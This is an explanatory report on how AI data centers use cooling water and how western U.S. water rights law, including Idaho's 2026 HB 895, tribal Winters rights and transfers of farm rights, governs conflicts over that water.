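# Water rights law and conflicts over cooling water for AI data centers

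## How data centers use water and what a water right is

A data center is a building or campus full of computers that store and process data. The computers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, which the operator has to remove constantly. Evaporating water removes it effectively. The growth of artificial intelligence (AI) has made new data centers far bigger than older ones and brought them to places where farms, towns and fisheries already rely on the local water. Water law determines who may take that water and who goes without in a shortage. Judges and legislators made these rules mostly for mills, irrigation and cities.

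Even the number of data centers in the United States is uncertain. *How Much Water Do Data Centers Use?* (Cooley and Shimabuku, 2026), a brief from the Pacific Institute, a California water research group, reports counts from 1,479 (the Department of Energy) to 4,982 (an industry directory). The growth in size is clearer. "Hyperscale" sites, the very large ones run by companies such as Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, made up about 20 percent of data center capacity in 2018 and 48 percent in 2025.

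### From the chip to the outdoor air

Water evaporates at only some points along the path heat takes out of a data center. *Estimating data center water use* (Masanet, 2026), a review from the University of California, Santa Barbara, traces that path loop by loop.

Heat from the chips first enters the server loop, where cool air or liquid passes over them and comes away warm. AI chips give off so much heat in so little space that operators often cool them with liquid, piped through sealed circuits that lose almost none of it. A heat exchanger, in which two fluids pass each other without mixing, then moves the heat into the building loop, which is also sealed. In many buildings, a chiller (essentially a large refrigerator) cools the building loop and moves its heat into the outdoor loop. The outdoor loop releases the heat, usually into the air. At sites that evaporate water, most of the water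 loss happens in this loop.

The operator's outdoor equipment therefore matters most. In an open cooling tower, warm water sprays down through rising air. Some of the water evaporates, carrying off heat, and the cooled remainder collects at the bottom and recirculates. Evaporation leaves minerals behind, so the operator has to drain some of the salty water ("blowdown") and add fresh water. The *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024) presents simulations of nine cooling systems done for Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research center. Chillers with cooling towers that made no use of cold weather consumed the most water.

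A dry cooler works like a car radiator. Fans blow outdoor air across coils that hold the warm liquid, and nothing evaporates. The liquid can never get colder than the air. Masanet's rule of thumb is a 5°C gap between the two, so if the racks can accept liquid at 45°C, a dry cooler is enough until the outdoor air reaches 40°C, which covers most hours of the year in most climates. Racks that need colder liquid need a chiller at much lower outdoor temperatures, and dry cooling has historically used more electricity.

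Adiabatic coolers are a middle option. They run dry in mild weather. On hot days they spray water into the incoming air, or draw the air through wet pads, so that evaporation cools it before it reaches the coils. Some buildings cool the air that flows to the servers the same way. Over a year, this method can use much less water than a cooling tower, but it uses that water in the hottest weeks, when rivers tend to be low and other users need water too.

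Developers now often describe a project as "closed loop", but a planning board can learn very little from that term about how much water the site will evaporate. The term is usually accurate for the pipes that run past the chips, but water may still evaporate on the roof. Even outdoor equipment can have a closed loop and still evaporate water, since one kind of cooling tower keeps its main liquid in a closed circuit and sprays separate water over the outside of the pipes. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a campus under construction in Indiana whose liquid-cooled system "recirculates the same water". The company behind it has still secured 8 million gallons a day from the local supplier for evaporative cooling in peak heat.

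### Water taken, water returned, water lost

"Water use" can mean several things, and much of the public argument about data centers comes from confusing them. Withdrawal is the water that someone takes from a river, lake or aquifer. Discharge is the part that goes back, often through a sewer and a treatment plant. Consumption is the difference, which for data centers is mostly evaporation. Masanet adds a fourth term, input, for the water that reaches the building, which can be less than the withdrawal because city pipes leak.

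The difference between withdrawal and consumption matters legally because people downstream rely partly on return flow, the water that other users send back, and a right granted decades ago may depend on it. Cooley and Shimabuku found 36 data centers for which companies reported both withdrawal and consumption. The typical one consumed 74 percent of what it withdrew, though individual sites ranged from 10 to 94 percent. Customers of American public water systems consume about 12 percent on average. So if a city sends 100 gallons to a typical data center, about 26 come back, compared with about 88 from its ordinary customers. A city could supply a data center without increasing its withdrawals, by drawing on savings elsewhere, and the river below the sewage plant would still carry less water. At the other extreme, a site that pumps seawater through its heat exchangers and straight back out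 withdraws a huge amount but consumes almost none.

Data centers also consume water indirectly through the electricity they use. Fuel-burning and nuclear power plants evaporate water for cooling, and the reservoirs behind hydroelectric dams lose water from their surface. Cooley and Shimabuku cite studies that put this indirect consumption at 2.4 to 12 times what data centers consume on site. Part of that range comes from differences in how analysts count reservoir evaporation. If an analyst attributes all the evaporation from American reservoirs to electricity, hydropower consumes 84 liters per kilowatt-hour. The figure falls to 4.32 liters if the analyst subtracts what the land would have lost before the dam and divides the rest among electricity, irrigation, flood control and other uses. Both figures appear in the literature that Masanet reviews.

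The ratio is of limited use in a dispute over a particular river, though. The power plant may be in another basin, its owner holds or buys its own water, and neighbors who object to the data center's permit usually cannot challenge the plant's water use. The indirect water is relevant to AI's effect on the country as a whole, and to the local dispute when the plant draws on the same source.

### Liters per kilowatt-hour

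The industry's standard measure is water usage effectiveness (WUE), the liters of water a site uses in a year divided by the kilowatt-hours of electricity its computing equipment uses in that year. Lower is better. Shehabi and colleagues modeled a U.S. average of 0.36 for 2023. For sites built around AI, Cooley and Shimabuku cite a figure of about 1.8, five times as high. Company averages for 2024 collected by Han and colleagues range from 0.06 to 1.36, so it is hard to say how much water a typical data center uses.

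A site whose computers draw 100 megawatts at full load for all 8,760 hours of a year uses 876 million kilowatt-hours for computing and, at a WUE of 1, 876 million liters of water. Western water lawyers count in acre-feet, the water that covers one acre to a depth of one foot (about 1,233 cubic meters, or 325,851 gallons). The site would use about 710 acre-feet a year, enough for a farmer to irrigate roughly 140 acres with five feet of water, a heavy application. At the average WUE of 0.36 the same computers would need about 256 acre-feet, and at 1.8 about 1,280. Filling the closed building loop, which happens once, would take at most 1.5 million liters by Masanet's estimate, less than the site would use in a day at a WUE of 1.

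The example calls for some caution because real sites seldom run at full load, and an annual average hides demand on the hottest days, which the city needs to know to size its pipes. The farm comparison is also approximate, because some of the water on a field seeps or runs off and serves someone else. The international standard for WUE allows a simple form that counts all the water entering the site, and another that subtracts water sent out for certain kinds of reuse. None of the 31 studies Masanet reviewed specified which version its figures followed. If the 710 acre-feet are water taken in, and the site consumes the typical 74 percent, the basin loses about 525 acre-feet.

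WUE measures efficiency, but the effect on a river depends on the total volume of water taken. An operator who halves the WUE and triples the number of servers takes 50% more water than before.

### National totals, and how far to trust them

The most widely used American figures for data center water use come from Shehabi and colleagues. They estimated electricity use from server shipments, the mix of cooling systems from market data and expert advice, and water use from more than a million simulations with weather records from 965 stations. They put on-site consumption at 21.2 billion liters in 2014 and 66 billion liters (17.4 billion gallons) in 2023. They estimated the water used to generate the electricity at nearly 800 billion liters (about 211 billion gallons) by multiplying 176 terawatt-hours by a regional grid average of 4.52 liters per kilowatt-hour. Anderson and Stellato's *Thirst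 for Data*, a survey of state legislation from the University of Colorado's Getches-Wilkinson Center, converts this to about 650,000 acre-feet, double Nevada's yearly allocation from the Colorado River.

The electricity figure may be too high and the on-site figure too low. The electricity figure assumes that every data center runs on the local grid mix. *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, points out that this leaves out power that companies generate on site or buy under special contracts, including some wind and solar power that needs little water. The on-site figure assumes that cooling equipment works as designed, which Shehabi and colleagues themselves call rare. Some hyperscale operators report a higher WUE than the model gives for similar systems.

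The projections differ more. Shehabi and colleagues expected hyperscale sites to consume 60 to 124 billion liters (16 to 33 billion gallons) in 2028. Anderson and Stellato give the projection for all American data centers that year as 32.8 billion gallons, but this matches the top of the range for hyperscale sites alone, so it understates the national total implied by the laboratory's upper case. For 2030, Han and colleagues projected that data centers would withdraw 80 to 150 billion gallons and consume 60 to 110 billion, based on what twelve large operators reported for 2024 and assuming that water use per unit of computing stays constant. If that rate instead improves by 10 percent a year, the totals drop by about half. The Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers*, a white paper for funders and campaigners, quotes the consumption range without the second scenario.

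A rough check suggests that water use could triple or more in seven years if cooling methods don't change. In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, the Berkeley laboratory's update on electricity, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) now expect data centers to use 649 terawatt-hours in 2030, with a range of 521 to 843. If on-site water use grew in step with electricity use from 2023, it would rise from 17.4 billion gallons to about 64 billion, near the bottom of the range that Han and colleagues give. But cooling methods may well change, because the newest AI racks tolerate warm liquid, which favors dry coolers.

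Masanet shows how much hangs on such choices. Almost every estimate comes down to one equation:

$$W = E \times \text{WUE} + E \times \text{PUE} \times \text{EWIF}$$

Here *W* is the total water, *E* is the electricity that the computing equipment uses, PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the whole site's electricity divided by the computers' share, and EWIF (energy water intensity factor) is the water behind each kilowatt-hour of supply. The first term is on-site water and the second is the water behind the electricity. For the United States in 2030, Masanet derived a low and a high figure for computing electricity from two scenarios by the Electric Power Research Institute, and combined them with the lowest and the highest values of the other three terms in the studies under review:

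| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Computing electricity (terawatt-hours) | 295 | 612 |
| WUE (liters per kilowatt-hour) | 0.22 | 2.5 |
| PUE | 1.04 | 1.75 |
| Water behind electricity (liters per kilowatt-hour) | 1.11 | 7.6 |
| Total consumption (liters) | about 0.4 trillion | about 9.7 trillion |

The results differ roughly 24-fold for the same country, year and definition of water. The gap could be wider, because other published forecasts of electricity demand differ more than these two scenarios do. Some answers within the range are more likely than others, and both ends look weak, the high end more so. The high case assumes evaporative cooling nearly everywhere, and Masanet traces its figure for the water used to generate electricity to data from 1995 to 2000. The low case assumes a large shift to advanced liquid cooling by 2030 and leaves out hydropower.

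Confusing withdrawal with consumption can be just as misleading. The trade publication Facilities Dive reports a projection by Ceres, a sustainability nonprofit, that data centers' indirect water use will grow by 4.1 to 7.6 trillion gallons by 2030. This figure is almost certainly a withdrawal, so it is not comparable with the Berkeley figure of 211 billion gallons for 2023, which measures consumption. Spread over the 649 terawatt-hours that Smith and colleagues expect, the projected increase comes to 24 to 44 liters per kilowatt-hour. Power plants other than hydroelectric ones consume less than 5 liters per kilowatt-hour, but they can withdraw more than 200 and return most of it.

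### Why a small total can be a large local one

Even using the Berkeley figures, data centers' direct and indirect water consumption combined is less than 1 percent of the national total, according to ITIF. Defenders of the industry often cite this figure, and it is a fair answer to the claim that AI is drying out the country. But it is almost useless to a farmer on a particular river, because water is heavy and expensive to move, and there is no national pool from which a wet state could supply a dry one.

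Google's data centers in The Dalles, a small city in a drought-prone part of Oregon, consumed about 550 million gallons of water in 2025, according to Anderson and Stellato. That is about 3 percent of the water that U.S. data centers consumed on site in 2023, but nearly 40 percent of the city's total consumption.

Water use also varies widely from site to site. Cooley and Shimabuku of the Pacific Institute found figures for 65 facilities worldwide. The median facility withdrew 44.3 million gallons a year (about 136 acre-feet) and the largest withdrew 1.41 billion (about 4,300 acre-feet). Industry representatives, citing a 2024 study for Virginia's legislature, have said that most data centers use no more water than a large office building, but the median facility in the Pacific Institute's sample withdrew 6.7 times as much as such a building. Both claims may be true, because the Virginia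 study covered data centers in one state, while the 65 facilities belong to the largest technology companies. A town negotiating over a new AI campus can expect withdrawals closer to those of the 65 facilities.

Location adds to the effect. Cooley and Shimabuku cite a Bloomberg analysis that found that two-thirds of the data centers built or in development since 2022 are in areas of high water stress, where people already use much of the available supply. They also cite the Pew Research Center, which found that 87 percent of existing centers are in urban areas, while more than two-thirds of planned ones are in rural areas. Rural water suppliers tend to be small, and the other large user is often a farm.

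### What a water right is

A water right is a legal entitlement to use a quantity of water for a purpose, usually without owning the water itself. In most places the public or the state owns a river while it flows, and the right holder may take a share, use it and let the rest flow on. A written right commonly specifies the source, the amount, where the holder takes the water, and the purpose. Changing any of these may require permission, because someone downstream probably relies on the existing arrangement.

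Most data centers hold no water right. Municipal systems supply 97 percent of their water, according to the Water Foundation, and Han and colleagues found few sites with their own wells or river intakes, partly because environmental reviews and water-right approvals make those sources risky. A company that buys from a city is a customer with a contract, so water rights law affects it through its supplier. The city or its wholesaler holds the right, and in a drought the strength of that right determines how much water the customers have to share.

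Three legal systems cover most disputes over surface water, while groundwater often follows its own rules. To compare the three, suppose the 100-megawatt site takes its 710 acre-feet from a river that also supplies a farm and a city. The farm has drawn 1,500 acre-feet a year since 1890, and the city has drawn 1,200 since 1925. In a dry year, the river yields only 2,000 acre-feet.

Prior appropriation is the system used in the western United States, where miners and irrigators often needed water far from any river. A user who takes water and puts it to beneficial use, meaning a use the law accepts as useful and not wasteful, acquires a right to that amount without having to own land on the bank. Each right has a priority date, and in a shortage the oldest right receives its full amount before the next receives anything. On the imaginary river, the farm takes 1,500 acre-feet, the city takes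 the last 500, and the data center, with a priority date of 2026, gets nothing. In the system's pure form, priority does not depend on how valuable each use is. A holder who stops using the water for long enough can lose the right, which gives farmers a reason to keep irrigating or to sell the right.

Riparian rights come from English common law and still underlie the law of the eastern United States. The right belongs to the owner of land beside a river or lake, who may make reasonable use of the water, and it generally survives even if the owner leaves it unused for decades. It has no fixed quantity or priority date, so in the dry year the farm has no first claim to its 1,500 acre-feet. Owners along the bank must accommodate one another, and if they cannot agree, a court weighs the uses, the harm and the alternatives, often after the damage has happened. A data center on the bank would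 have much the same right as the old farm. One a mile inland would have no riparian right and would need to buy riverside land or find a supplier. Even riverside land might not help if state law confines the water to the parcel that touches the river.

Under administrative allocation, a public agency decides who may take water, by permit, license or concession. Spain and England work this way, and many eastern American states have added permit requirements to their riparian law. Most western states issue permits too, but there priority dates still determine who gets water in a shortage. An applicant states how much water it wants, from where and for what purpose. The agency checks whether the source can sustain the withdrawal, and in many systems neighbors can object before construction begins. The agency can attach conditions, such as a duty to stop pumping when the river falls below a certain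 level. It often grants the water for a fixed number of years, and a later government may be able to change the terms at renewal. Who loses water in the dry year depends on the permit's conditions and on any ranking of uses in the statute. The data center might have to stop entirely, or all three users might have to cut back by the same percentage.

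## New water rights under the rule of first in time

A company that wants its own water for a data center in the western United States can ask the state for a new right. Most prior appropriation states handle these requests in much the same way, although in Colorado special water courts decide them. Idaho is a useful example because its legislature changed the rules in 2026 only for data centers.

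### From application to license

Almost everyone in Idaho now has to apply for a water right before using the water. Until 1963 for groundwater and 1971 for surface water, Idahoans could acquire a right by taking water and using it, according to Cefalo's *2025 Legislation Revising the Domestic Exemption* (2025), a presentation by a regional manager at the state's water agency.

Under the Idaho Department of Water Resources' *Water Appropriation Rules*, an application receives its priority date only when it reaches the department complete and with the fee. An applicant who waits three years for a decision keeps that date but may not take any water in the meantime.

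The director of the department can grant only "unappropriated" water, meaning what remains after all existing rights, including those that federal law reserves. In much of Idaho, none remains. The Eastern Snake Plain Aquifer lies under about 11,000 square miles of farmland and feeds the Snake River through springs. The Idaho Department of Water Resources' *Amended Snake River Basin Moratorium Order* (2024) estimates that the aquifer lost roughly 14 million acre-feet between 1952 and 2022. The department also modeled the applications pending in 2022 and found that granting them would eventually reduce the river's flow by 73,000 acre-feet a year. The director concluded that the basin had little or no water left for new consumptive uses and suspended most applications. Cefalo explained that most newcomers to the upper basin can get water only by buying an existing right and moving it.

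In March 2026, the director also stopped new groundwater permits in southern Canyon County for five years, putting 21 applications on hold. The Idaho Business Review's *Idaho halts new groundwater permits in southern Canyon County for 5 years* (2026) reports that the director did this because the department lacked enough data about the aquifer.

If some water is left, the applicant has to show a beneficial use. This is rarely an obstacle for a data center, since the rules list industrial and commercial uses alongside irrigation and households. Showing how much water the project needs is harder. Applicants requesting more than 5 cubic feet per second have to submit their peak and average demand, the volume they will consume each year, and letters of comment from the local government, the wildlife agency and any irrigation district in the area. The rules waive these requirements for smaller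 requests, unless the director asks for the information. The 100-megawatt site in the earlier example, which uses 710 acre-feet a year, draws about 1 cubic foot per second on average. It could peak at several times that and still qualify for the waiver.

Public notice has a similar threshold. The Idaho Legislature's statute on new rights, *Notice upon receipt of application*, requires the director to publish each application online and in a county newspaper once a week for two weeks, but it requires statewide publication only for requests above 10 cubic feet per second or 1,000 acre-feet. Anyone "concerned" then has ten days from the last notice to file a written protest and pay a fee, which entitles them to a hearing within 60 days. If nobody protests and the application meets the requirements, the director may approve it without a hearing.

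A large number of protests does not by itself defeat an application. In neighboring Utah, opponents of one data center project filed more than 3,800 protests in the spring of 2026, according to FOX 13 News' *State agencies start scrutinizing Box Elder County data center project*. The previous record was about 1,200. A state official told the public radio station KUER (2026) that the decision would depend only on the law and the evidence. One farmer's protest that includes measurements from a nearby well may therefore have more effect than many form letters.

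The director can refuse an Idaho application if the use would reduce the water available under existing rights, the supply is too small for the purpose, the applicant is speculating or acting in bad faith, or the applicant can't pay for the works. The director can also refuse it if the use would conflict with the local public interest, run contrary to the conservation of Idaho's water, or, when the water would be used outside the area it comes from, harm that area's economy. The applicant has the final burden of persuasion on all these grounds, but protesters must present the first evidence on local matters they know better than the applicant.

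"Local public interest" gives the director the most discretion. The Idaho Legislature's *Definitions* limit it to the interest that people nearby have in how the use affects "the public water resource". The department's rules, however, require the director to consider jobs and revenue as well as recreation, fish and wildlife. The rules are hard to reconcile with the definition, because a data center's payroll is not an effect on the water. A project that conflicts with the local public interest can still go ahead if conditions would resolve the conflict, or if the director finds an overriding state or national need for it. A developer of AI infrastructure would presumably argue that there is such a need.

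Such a review can be thorough. In *Shokal v. Dunn*, a 1985 Idaho case about a trout company's application, the department had held four days of hearings and written a 32-page decision. It granted the application on the condition that the company later show it could meet certain requirements.

An approved applicant receives a permit, which lets the holder build the works and start using water by a deadline. The holder then has to prove the use. An examiner checks how much water the works deliver and where it goes, and the state issues a license for the amount actually used, which may be smaller than the amount on the permit. The license keeps the priority date of the application.

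### Speculation and unused rights

To keep people from claiming rivers under first in time just by filing paperwork, Idaho's rules define speculation as seeking a permit without intending to put the water to beneficial use with reasonable diligence. The director judges intent by the applicant's actions. The applicant must have legal access to the land, be in the process of obtaining the other permits, and show that financing is reasonably probable. A developer still comparing six sites would struggle to reserve water at all of them. The rules don't forbid profit, and an owner may build the project and then sell it.

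Under Idaho law, the holder of an established right forfeits it after five years without beneficial use, with exceptions. The state's supreme court held in 1997 that a holder can also lose part of a right this way. If a company obtains 710 acre-feet for four identical buildings and completes only one, it would use about 178 acre-feet and could fail to secure the rest, or lose it later.

Critics often say that forfeiture rewards waste. They are partly right, but Idaho and several other states protect water that a holder leaves unused because of recognized conservation practices. Timing is a clearer problem for data centers, because companies build campuses in phases and change their cooling between phases, and the law makes it difficult to hold water for a building that may never exist. Cities have more freedom. For example, an Idaho city may hold rights for "reasonably anticipated future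 needs" over a planning period that the department accepts.

### Who gets water when the river falls

In this version of the earlier example, the farm, the city and the data center have rights to 60, 30 and 20 units of the river, 110 in all. The table shows how much water each user receives as the river falls, ignoring water that one user returns for the next.

| River flow | Farm (1890) | City (1925) | Data center (2026) |
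|---|---|---|---|
| 120 units | 60 | 30 | 20 |
| 100 units | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| 80 units | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| 50 units | 50 | 0 | 0 |

A flow of 80 units is 73 percent of what the three users may take. The farm loses nothing, the city loses a third of its water, and the data center loses all of its water. If all three had to cut back by the same percentage, the data center would get about 14.5 units. Under priority, it gets nothing until the river rises above 90 units.

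In Idaho, a water shortage can cut off groundwater rights that are more than a century old. On May 30, 2024, the director of the Idaho Department of Water Resources ordered groundwater users on the Eastern Snake Plain to stop pumping under listed rights dated after March 31, 1954 (*Order Revising April 2024 Forecast Supply and Amending Curtailment Order*, 2024). In 2026, the cutoff was October 11, 1900. The department predicted that farmers with older rights to river water would be short by 181,600 acre-feet, and it ordered a halt to pumping under 924 groundwater rights, according to East Idaho News' *Curtailment order targets 924 groundwater rights across eastern Idaho* (2026). The order covered rights held by the city of Chubbuck, the food company J.R. Simplot and a school district, among others.

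The order exempted users with an approved mitigation plan, an agreement to make up for the harm their pumping does to older rights. Members of one groundwater district had to cut their use by 25 percent instead of stopping. The school district was a member, and one of its facilities directors said the cut affected only lawn watering at one high school. Chubbuck still had water when East Idaho News asked, and was looking for a way to comply. A late right is therefore worth more than the table suggests if its holder can pay to join such a plan or supply replacement water.

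A data center is a bad match for a water right that may fail in August. A farmer who expects a shortage can leave a field unplanted and lose one crop, though an orchard owner has less choice. A data center runs around the clock, and if evaporation is its only means of cooling, the operator has to shut down computers soon after the water stops. Under Idaho's rules, the director can refuse an application if the water would not be available for long enough to make the project economically feasible, and an application for a data center that needs water all summer could fail on that ground alone.

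On a large rural campus, the operator could feasibly store enough water to last 60 days. At its average rate, the 100-megawatt site would use about 117 acre-feet in that time, enough to fill a 12-acre pond nearly ten feet deep. Summer demand would exceed the average, so the pond would have to be bigger, and the operator would need a right to fill it. The operator could also install dry coolers as a backup, but a company that has paid for enough dry cooling to get through the hottest weeks may not need the river. Companies therefore look for older rights or for a city that has some.

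### Tribal rights that outrank the farms

The farm's 1890 date may not be the oldest on the river. In *Winters v. United States* (1908), the Supreme Court considered the Fort Belknap Reservation in Montana, which the federal government and the tribes living there had created by an 1888 agreement that didn't mention water. Settlers upstream dammed and diverted the Milk River, and they argued that they had used the water before the reservation did. The Court ruled against them because creating the reservation had also reserved the water it needed. The reservation was meant to let its residents support themselves, partly by farming, and dry land was useless for that.

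These rights, known as Winters rights, differ from ordinary ones in two ways that affect everyone else on a river. First, their priority date is usually no later than the creation of the reservation, even if the tribe first uses the water a century later, and the tribe keeps them even if it doesn't use the water. Second, their size depends on need. In *Arizona v. California* (1963), the Supreme Court measured them by how much land on a reservation could practicably be irrigated. Winters rights can be large. The Gila River Indian Community in Arizona has settled rights to roughly 650,000 acre-feet, according to Anderson and Stellato.

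The imaginary river might also have a reservation from 1868 with a right to 40 units that it has never used. The farm and the city have used that water for generations. Once the tribe starts using it, a flow of 80 units gives the tribe 40 and the farm 40. The city, which used to get 20 in such a year, gets nothing. The data center was already getting nothing, but it now needs a flow of 150 units instead of 110 to get its full supply.

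Tribal rights that no court or settlement has quantified are the most difficult for a company. A river may appear to have spare water, and a new user may receive a permit for it, but a settlement twenty years later can allocate that water to a tribe with a priority date in the 1800s. Federal reserved rights can also apply to other federal land and can restrict pumping from wells. In *Cappaert v. United States* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld limits on ranchers' pumping in Nevada because the pumping was lowering a pool that the government had reserved in 1952, partly to protect a rare fish.

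### Idaho's HB 895

Idaho legislators introduced House Bill 895 on March 13, 2026. It passed the House 58 to 10 and the Senate 32 to 1 (Idaho Legislature, *H0895*), and the governor signed it on April 2. The law took effect on July 1 and has two parts that work differently.

The first part is a set of findings, which Anderson and Stellato reprint. The legislature declares that data centers need significant amounts of water, and that using this water conflicts with the local public interest, is contrary to conservation in Idaho, and will hurt the local economy of the source area when the data center is elsewhere. The last three findings match, almost word for word, the last three of the seven grounds for refusing a new right. The director normally reaches such conclusions about one project after looking at evidence, but the legislature has reached them in advance about an industry.

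That doesn't quite require the director to refuse. The law requires findings on these criteria for each new right or transfer. It also states the legislature's intent that the director "consider" the legislature's findings, but doesn't specify how much weight to give them. A director could still approve a project with conditions or because of overriding need. But the legislature's findings now favor protesters, and the applicant, who already had the burden of persuasion, has to explain why this data center is different.

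The findings apply "for purposes of" two sections of the Idaho Code. One governs transfers of existing rights, and the other (reproduced in Idaho LexGraph, an online copy of the code) covers temporary approvals that need no published notice. Neither is the section with the seven grounds for refusing an ordinary new right, so an applicant's lawyer might argue that the findings don't apply to ordinary applications. The argument would probably fail because the next paragraph of the law refers expressly to new appropriations, but the omission could still lead to litigation.

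Utah has done the opposite. Western Water's *Utah law narrows data center water protests* (2026) reports that House Bill 60, in force since May 6, 2026, gives the state engineer less authority to weigh broad concerns about public welfare. Objections based on a data center's general effects thus became weaker in Utah and stronger in a neighboring state within two months.

The second part of HB 895, the Idaho Legislature's *Limitations on consumptive use* (2026), bans data centers that begin construction on or after July 1, 2026, from using water consumptively for cooling unless it comes from a "municipal, water district, or water and sewer district water system". Idaho's definition of consumptive use includes water that turns to vapor and can't be recovered, so these data centers can't run cooling towers on private wells. The ban applies however old the water right is, so a company that bought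 the farm's 1890 right still couldn't evaporate the water for cooling. In the upper Snake basin, where purchase is usually the only way to get a private right of any size, the ban probably matters more than the findings.

Representative Britt Raybould, a sponsor, said in the Idaho Senate Resources & Environment Committee's *Minutes* (2026) that a large evaporative cooling system could consume up to 100 million gallons of water a year, a hybrid system 40 to 60 percent as much, and a closed loop about 100,000 gallons, mostly to replace losses. The 100 million figure is low for the biggest sites, since Google's data centers in The Dalles consumed more than five times as much in 2025. Because the ban has no minimum, a strict reader could apply it even to the small amount of water that a closed loop loses. Raybould evidently regarded such systems as non-consumptive and wanted companies to adopt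 them.

If the state accepts that reading, a company with a closed loop may hardly need to deal with the water agency. Idaho lets anyone pump up to 2.8 acre-feet of groundwater a year (about 912,000 gallons) for most purposes without a permit, which is nine times what Raybould said such a site uses.

The law's main weakness is its exemption for public suppliers, as Anderson and Stellato acknowledge while praising the law as a model for other western states. Most data centers buy their water from a city. Idaho's definition of municipal purposes includes industrial use, so a city with spare rights can often serve a new data center without applying for anything, and the findings are then not required. A city without spare rights has more difficulty, because the moratorium also covers cities and the director presumes that a new municipal use will consume all its water unless the applicant proves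 otherwise.

The exemption is also loosely worded. In Idaho, a "water district" is often a body the state creates to measure diversions and enforce priority, with no water to sell. But Raybould described the exemption as covering a district that could contract to provide water. It is unclear whether an irrigation district qualifies.

The Idaho Conservation League's *HB 895* (2026) defends the law by arguing that public supply keeps water use under closer management. This is plausible for a city with meters and a careful council, but less convincing for a small town that wants the tax revenue.

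### One industry or every user

The main objection to HB 895 is that it singles out one industry. In *House Bill 895*, an analysis for the free-market Idaho Freedom Foundation, Miller (2026) calls this inconsistent with equal protection. Food processors, paper mills and power plants also use a lot of water, and a large golf course can use more than some data centers. Miller adds that the law doesn't say what counts as a significant amount of water or distinguish wet areas from dry ones.

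This constitutional argument is weak because American courts usually let legislatures regulate one industry at a time if they have any rational basis for it. A challenger might do better with Idaho's own constitution, which says the right to appropriate unappropriated water from natural streams "shall never be denied", except for limits on its use for power. But the state has run a permit system and public-interest review alongside that clause for decades, and a challenger would have little to claim in a basin with no unappropriated water.

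The argument is much stronger as a criticism of policy. By Raybould's own numbers, one data center may use a thousand times as much water as another. A closed-loop site that needs about as much water as a single household falls under the same finding as one that evaporates 100 million gallons. The finding is wrong about the closed-loop site, and it doesn't help the director tell the two apart.

*Turning the Tide*, a 2026 student Note by Asim in the *Vanderbilt Journal of Entertainment and Technology Law*, takes a more general approach. Asim argues that prior appropriation gives too much weight to who came first and has drifted from its original purpose of promoting efficient beneficial use. The Note proposes making beneficial use, rather than priority, the central principle and the test of a proper right. It would also make transparency about consumption a critical factor, since the water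 is a public resource.

Because both tests could apply to every user, they largely avoid Miller's objection. Whether applying the first to everyone would restrain data centers depends on what "efficient" means. If it means using the least water for a given job, an evaporative data center does badly, because it could use dry cooling instead, whose main drawback is that it uses more electricity. But a data center produces far more value per gallon than a hay field, so if courts ranked users on the imaginary river that way, they could take water from the 1890 farm and give it to the company that arrived in 2026. That version of the reform would work against Asim's aim of protecting communities from AI developers.

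Weakening priority would also harm people unconnected to AI. A farmer can borrow against an 1890 right because the bank can predict how much water it will yield in a dry year. If judges could reorder users by efficiency, banks could no longer make that prediction reliably, and right holders would claim compensation for lost property. The proposal is easier to defend if states limit it to new applications. The director could then ask whether an applicant can do the same job with less water, and refuse the excess, without changing existing rights.

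The transparency reform looks even better. Idaho already requires large applicants to state how much water they will consume, and the main gap is the waiver for anyone requesting 5 cubic feet per second or less. Lowering that threshold would cover most big data centers, along with paper mills and food processors. Neighbors would then have the information they need before the ten-day protest period ends.

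Some legislators have tried versions of these ideas. Oklahoma's SB 259 classifies the use of groundwater for traditional evaporative cooling at data centers as "waste", according to the Western States Water Council's *Data Centers Topical Report* (2026). Waste has never counted as beneficial use under prior appropriation, so SB 259 relies on an existing concept, but it applies that concept to only one industry. ITIF prefers technology-neutral performance standards and a local watershed review for every large project.

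A bill pending in Missouri when Anderson and Stellato wrote shows how hard neutrality is to achieve. It would require a permit for anyone who withdraws an average of more than 2 million gallons a day in a month, whatever the industry. But it exempts agriculture and public water systems, so a data center on city water would again need no permit. Even with its own supply, the 100-megawatt site would normally fall below the threshold, since it uses about 630,000 gallons a day.

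*The Data Center Water Panic Has a Better Answer* (2026), published in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, argues that if water rights are clear and tradable, nobody needs to decide whether a data center uses too much water or cools wastefully, because it has to buy its water from a willing seller. A closed basin already works somewhat like this, since a newcomer has to find a seller. HB 895 keeps data centers out of that market if they want the water for evaporative cooling, however much they offer.

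## Moving farm water rights to a data center

A company that finds a willing seller in a closed basin must ask the state to change the water right from irrigating the seller's land to cooling a data center elsewhere before it can use the water. Other people who depend on the same source can object.

### Buying the right and changing it

In most western states, an owner can sell a water right separately from the land. The buyer's lawyers check who owns the right, how old it is, and whether the farm has used the water recently enough to avoid forfeiture. Sometimes an irrigation district holds the right, so the farmer can't sell it. The contract often makes payment conditional on state approval of the transfer, since the right is worth little to a data center if the water has to stay on the farm.

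The company can also lease the water. The farmer leaves the land unirrigated (fallowing), collects rent, and gets the water back when the lease ends. Leasing suits temporary needs, such as construction or backup water during droughts. A company that expects to run a campus for thirty years will usually want to own the right.

To use a farm's water right, a data center company normally needs approval for a new purpose (cooling instead of irrigation), a new place of use, and a new point of diversion, where the water leaves the river or the ground. The changed right keeps its old priority date, which is much of its value to the company.

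New Mexico's procedure for groundwater is fairly typical. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Emergency Verified Petition for Writ of Mandamus and Request for Stay* (2026), a court filing by an environmental group, quotes the statute. The owner must show that the change won't impair existing rights, be contrary to conservation of water in the state, or harm the state's public welfare. The owner must also give the same public notice as for a new right. Anyone whose water right would be harmed can protest. Others can protest on conservation or public welfare grounds, but only if the change would affect them "substantially and specifically". After a protest, the State Engineer, the official in charge of water rights, can deny the application or order a hearing before deciding. At the hearing, the parties present evidence and cross-examine each other's witnesses.

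Utah is now considering a request of this kind for Stratos, the Box Elder County data center that drew a record number of protests in the spring. The developer, a company led by the investor Kevin O'Leary, wants a water right as part of a ranch land purchase. Opponents filed more than 900 formal protests against this request by the December 1, 2026, deadline, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Protest period over Stratos Project water rights ends, so what happens next?* (2026). The state engineer had not yet decided.

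### Why the buyer gets less water than the farm diverted

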